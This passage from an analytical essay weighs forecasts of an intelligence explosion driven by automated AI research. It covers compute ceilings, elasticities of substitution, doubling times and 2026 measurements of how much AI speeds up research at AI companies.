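A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same answers as the full simulation. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so with computing power fixed, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep up the same overall pace. If software progress sped up once and then continued at a constant pace, three years of progress in one year would therefore require a sixfold speed-up, and ten years would require a twentyfold one. Forethought spreads the initial speed-up evenly between 2 and 32 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 60 percent chance of at least a sixfold speed-up and a 17 percent chance of at least a twentyfold one. The full simulation gives 57 and 18 percent.

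The feedback loop therefore has little effect on how often a year of research reaches these totals, probably because it speeds up progress in some runs and slows it in others. When r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. The loop matters much more for short bursts. Ten years of progress in four months is thirty times the recent pace, a speed that Davidson and Houlden rule out for a whole year. At a constant pace, such a burst would take a sixtyfold speed-up, which is outside the assumed range, yet it happens in about 10 percent of the simulations.

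The one-year forecast thus depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which nobody has observed. One estimate comes from a survey of five AI researchers, who expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations, and they are even less sure how far software is from its limit than how large the initial speed-up will be.

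More detailed models have the same problem. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly AI will improve afterwards. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the group's model has 33 parameters, and that one of them, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. When the group introduced the model in *AI Futures Model* (2025), it forecast full coding automation three to five years later than it had before, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

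The group's latest estimates, from 2026, are for somewhat slower takeoffs. Its model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its forecasters also gives a 25 percent chance that, because of other delays, getting from automated coding to AI that matches top experts would take at least six months.

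These models rely on guessed values, which is a good reason to distrust any exact probability they produce. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because the true values could be higher or lower than the guesses.

### More copies and better researchers

Most of these models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from greater capability, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research no matter how many AI systems are running, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires efficiency and capability each to have an r-like ratio above 1.

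For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 per year) by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories (0.86 per year). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he gets 3.45, using the growth of time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks. When he varies the inputs, both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe the past.

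The simulation results depend most on the growth rate of efficiency. No explosions occur in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth produce one. The capability estimate is probably too high, since it counts AI as able to do any task shorter than the time horizon, even one with no checkable answer.

Tadepalli's ratios also assume that research effort and technology have been growing steadily together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as an open problem how to measure the returns to research without such steady growth. AI companies have hired rapidly since 2022, so this problem applies to the data that forecasters use.

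*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) covers research on both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow the rest.

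### The ceiling set by fixed computing power

Automated researchers need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips for experiments, most of the researchers may have to wait for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Extra thinking can't replace experiments at all if the elasticity is zero, but if it is 1, as Forethought assumes, more thinking always helps, although each addition helps less.

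A standard economic formula shows how much the elasticity matters. If L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, both measured relative to today, then

research = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity. The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are one researcher's guess at the importance of labour and computing power. The table keeps C at 1 and raises labour 900-fold, as in Forethought's scenario.

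| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 900 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.67 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 24 |
| 1 | 42 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could do only 2.2 times as much research as today, and more chips would be the only way to raise that limit. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, because research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find.

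The evidence fits either conclusion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate elasticities of substitution that range from near zero to high enough for easy substitution. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion can't happen.

People who expect a strict ceiling argue that small experiments show too little about what works in large models. More efficient algorithms wouldn't necessarily help. If an algorithm halves the cost of both experiments and the largest training runs, and the company uses the savings to train a model twice as large, a full-scale experiment costs as much as before.

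Optimists reply that researchers already use small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and that a huge AI workforce could get better at this, choose experiments more carefully, and catch mistakes before wasting a run. In interviews for AI 2027, human researchers guessed that they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. That suggests a fairly loose limit, but the cut in Forethought's scenario is much larger than tenfold. Each AI researcher would have a thirtieth of the computing power for experiments that a person has now and would think 30 times as fast, so it would have 1/900 as much for each hour of thinking.

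The dispute matters less if companies keep buying chips. If the computing power for experiments grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the ceiling would rise by the same factor. The forecasts for software growth are much faster than that, so the ceiling would still limit it.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

Some models predict infinite progress by a particular date. In 1985, for example, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems that design faster computers for themselves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

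Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a result requires the generation time, the time for one trip around the loop, to shrink towards zero. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement.

Growth can accelerate even if the time between generations is fixed. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months, and software efficiency doubles once in the first quarter, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Efficiency has then doubled 15 times in a year.

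The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation took three months, developers would have to improve software efficiency about 300-fold per generation to double it every 11 days on average. They might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run. Training delays make the fastest forecasts harder to reach but, like construction delays for factories, they don't set a maximum growth rate on their own.

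### The forecasts as growth rates

Forethought reports its results in years of progress, which have to be converted into doublings for comparison with past records. It describes recent progress as tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, or about 10 doublings. Forethought also assumes that software alone has recently doubled every three months, which would give 2.4 times as many doublings. The table uses the lower conversion. The higher one would put ten years of progress beyond Forethought's own limits on software.

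| Measurement or forecast | Window | Doublings per year | Doubling time | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, recent trend | almost 3 years | 3.3 | 3.6 months | 2.3 |
| Time horizons, fastest burst | 2.5 months | about 6 | 2 months | about 4 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, whole record | almost 2 years | 2.7 | 4.5 months | 1.9 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, best quarter | 3 months | 12 | 1 month | 8.6 |
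| Chan and colleagues, average | 17 months | 6.3 | 1.9 months | 4.4 |
| Chan and colleagues, tenfold pace | end of the 17 months | 27 | 2 weeks | 18 |
| Forethought, 3 years in one | 1 year | 10 | 37 days | 6.9 |
| Forethought, 10 years in one | 1 year | 33 | 11 days | 23 |
| Forethought, 30 years in one | 1 year | 100 | 4 days | 69 |

A doubling every 11 days is also ten times as fast as the current trend in time horizons. At that pace, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow past 2,000 hours, about a full working year, in ten weeks.

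If the cap claim is right and the speedrun's best quarter is the record, automated AI research could make three years of progress in one year but not ten. If the record is the fastest burst in time horizons, it could do neither. The speedrun is the closer match because it measures software progress on fixed hardware, but it involves one small model, and many known improvements had yet to be applied when the contest began. Making three years of progress in one year would also require nearly the speedrun's peak pace for four times as long. In the speedrun, the sustained rate was only 22 percent of the peak.

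A cap based on either record also assumes that the conditions behind it will continue. People did most of the research that produced these rates, and staff at leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. A company that increased its research labour 900-fold within months would change the input that mattered most, so the old record would no longer be a sound limit.

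The cap would be justified if experiments, rather than labour, limited the speed of research. Even then, a forecaster should calculate the cap from the elasticity of substitution and the supply of chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, research could go at most 2.2 times as fast as today. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double about every seven weeks, slightly faster than in their fastest burst so far.

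Automation could also be a one-time gain, like the hiring of unemployed workers in wartime America. If r is below 1, there is no explosion and the burst of progress from automation eventually fades, but it could still be very large. Suppose r is 0.8 and software initially doubles every 11 days. If the pace of research rises in proportion to the workforce, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. The first ten doublings, which are three years of progress by Forethought's measure, take about nine months, and the eleventh takes two months.

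The predictor claim is more plausible if it refers to progress per unit of research effort. If a company's efficiency grows twice as fast because its research effort is also growing twice as fast, r hasn't changed, and the burst is no reason to expect more from automation. If growth in effort stayed the same, r has doubled. Tadepalli's simulations show how much that would matter, but they assume the relationship instead of testing it. Nobody can check whether high returns in the past predict high returns after automation, because there is no completed case of automated AI research.

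As evidence for the possibility claim, the speedrun shows that training speed can double in a month, but not that it could keep doubling at that rate. To sustain that pace, AI researchers would have to produce new techniques as quickly as the contestants borrowed old ones. More labour might make this possible, but the contest provides little evidence that it would.

### How much AI already speeds up research

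In 2026, companies began to publish measurements of AI's effect on their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80 percent of it. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

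Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code raises research output as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work hasn't sped up, a standard formula gives a total output per researcher about 2.8 times as high (the square root of 8). His central estimate is about 2.5, since some of the new code is probably long-winded or barely useful. Research also needs computing power, which AI coding doesn't supply. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output speeds up research overall by a factor of about 1.8. Kwa gives this as his own view and says that others at METR disagree.

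Anthropic's own estimates are consistent with that figure. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's October assessment, which attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, also implies a speed-up of about 1.7.

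OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene at least once. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to AI alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

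Forecasters disagree even more about how today's gains would grow. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares views of how much faster staff would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. The last column extends each view to Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour, assuming that every doubling of labour multiplies the pace by the same factor.

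| Source of the estimate | Labour gain needed to double the pace | Pace with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's formula | 3.5-fold | 42 times today's |
| Redwood Research | about 5-fold | 19 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8-fold | 10 times |
| Anthropic | roughly 40-fold | 4 times |

The Anthropic row uses ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, because the company said that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research considers that estimate far too pessimistic. These are long extrapolations, and they are probably too generous in treating 30 extra copies as being as useful as one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast. But they show that people looking at the same laboratory can reach estimates that differ tenfold for the input that matters most to the one-year forecast.

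### From short tasks to whole projects

AI has achieved its largest measured speed-ups on short tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A research project also involves choosing the problem, judging surprising results and deciding when to give up. Anthropic says its models remain much weaker at such judgement.

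Speeding up one part of a project helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 52 times as fast, the project finishes only 1.96 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it.

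Kwa argues that the limit can't be completely rigid. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would free only the half of researchers' time spent coding. They could then finish twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code, but they merged eight times as much. Either extra code can partly replace other work, or researchers are producing a lot of code that adds little. Kwa takes the second explanation seriously, citing a METR trial from early 2025 in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people's impressions of their own speed may still be unreliable.

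Anthropic has also tested its AI on something closer to a whole project. It gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This is good evidence that AI can carry out a long investigation once someone has defined success, but defining success is often a large part of the work.

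Anthropic's broadest measure covers all its model research and development. The company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated each one. The share of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If AI did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, an eightfold speed-up would require AI to do seven eighths of the work.
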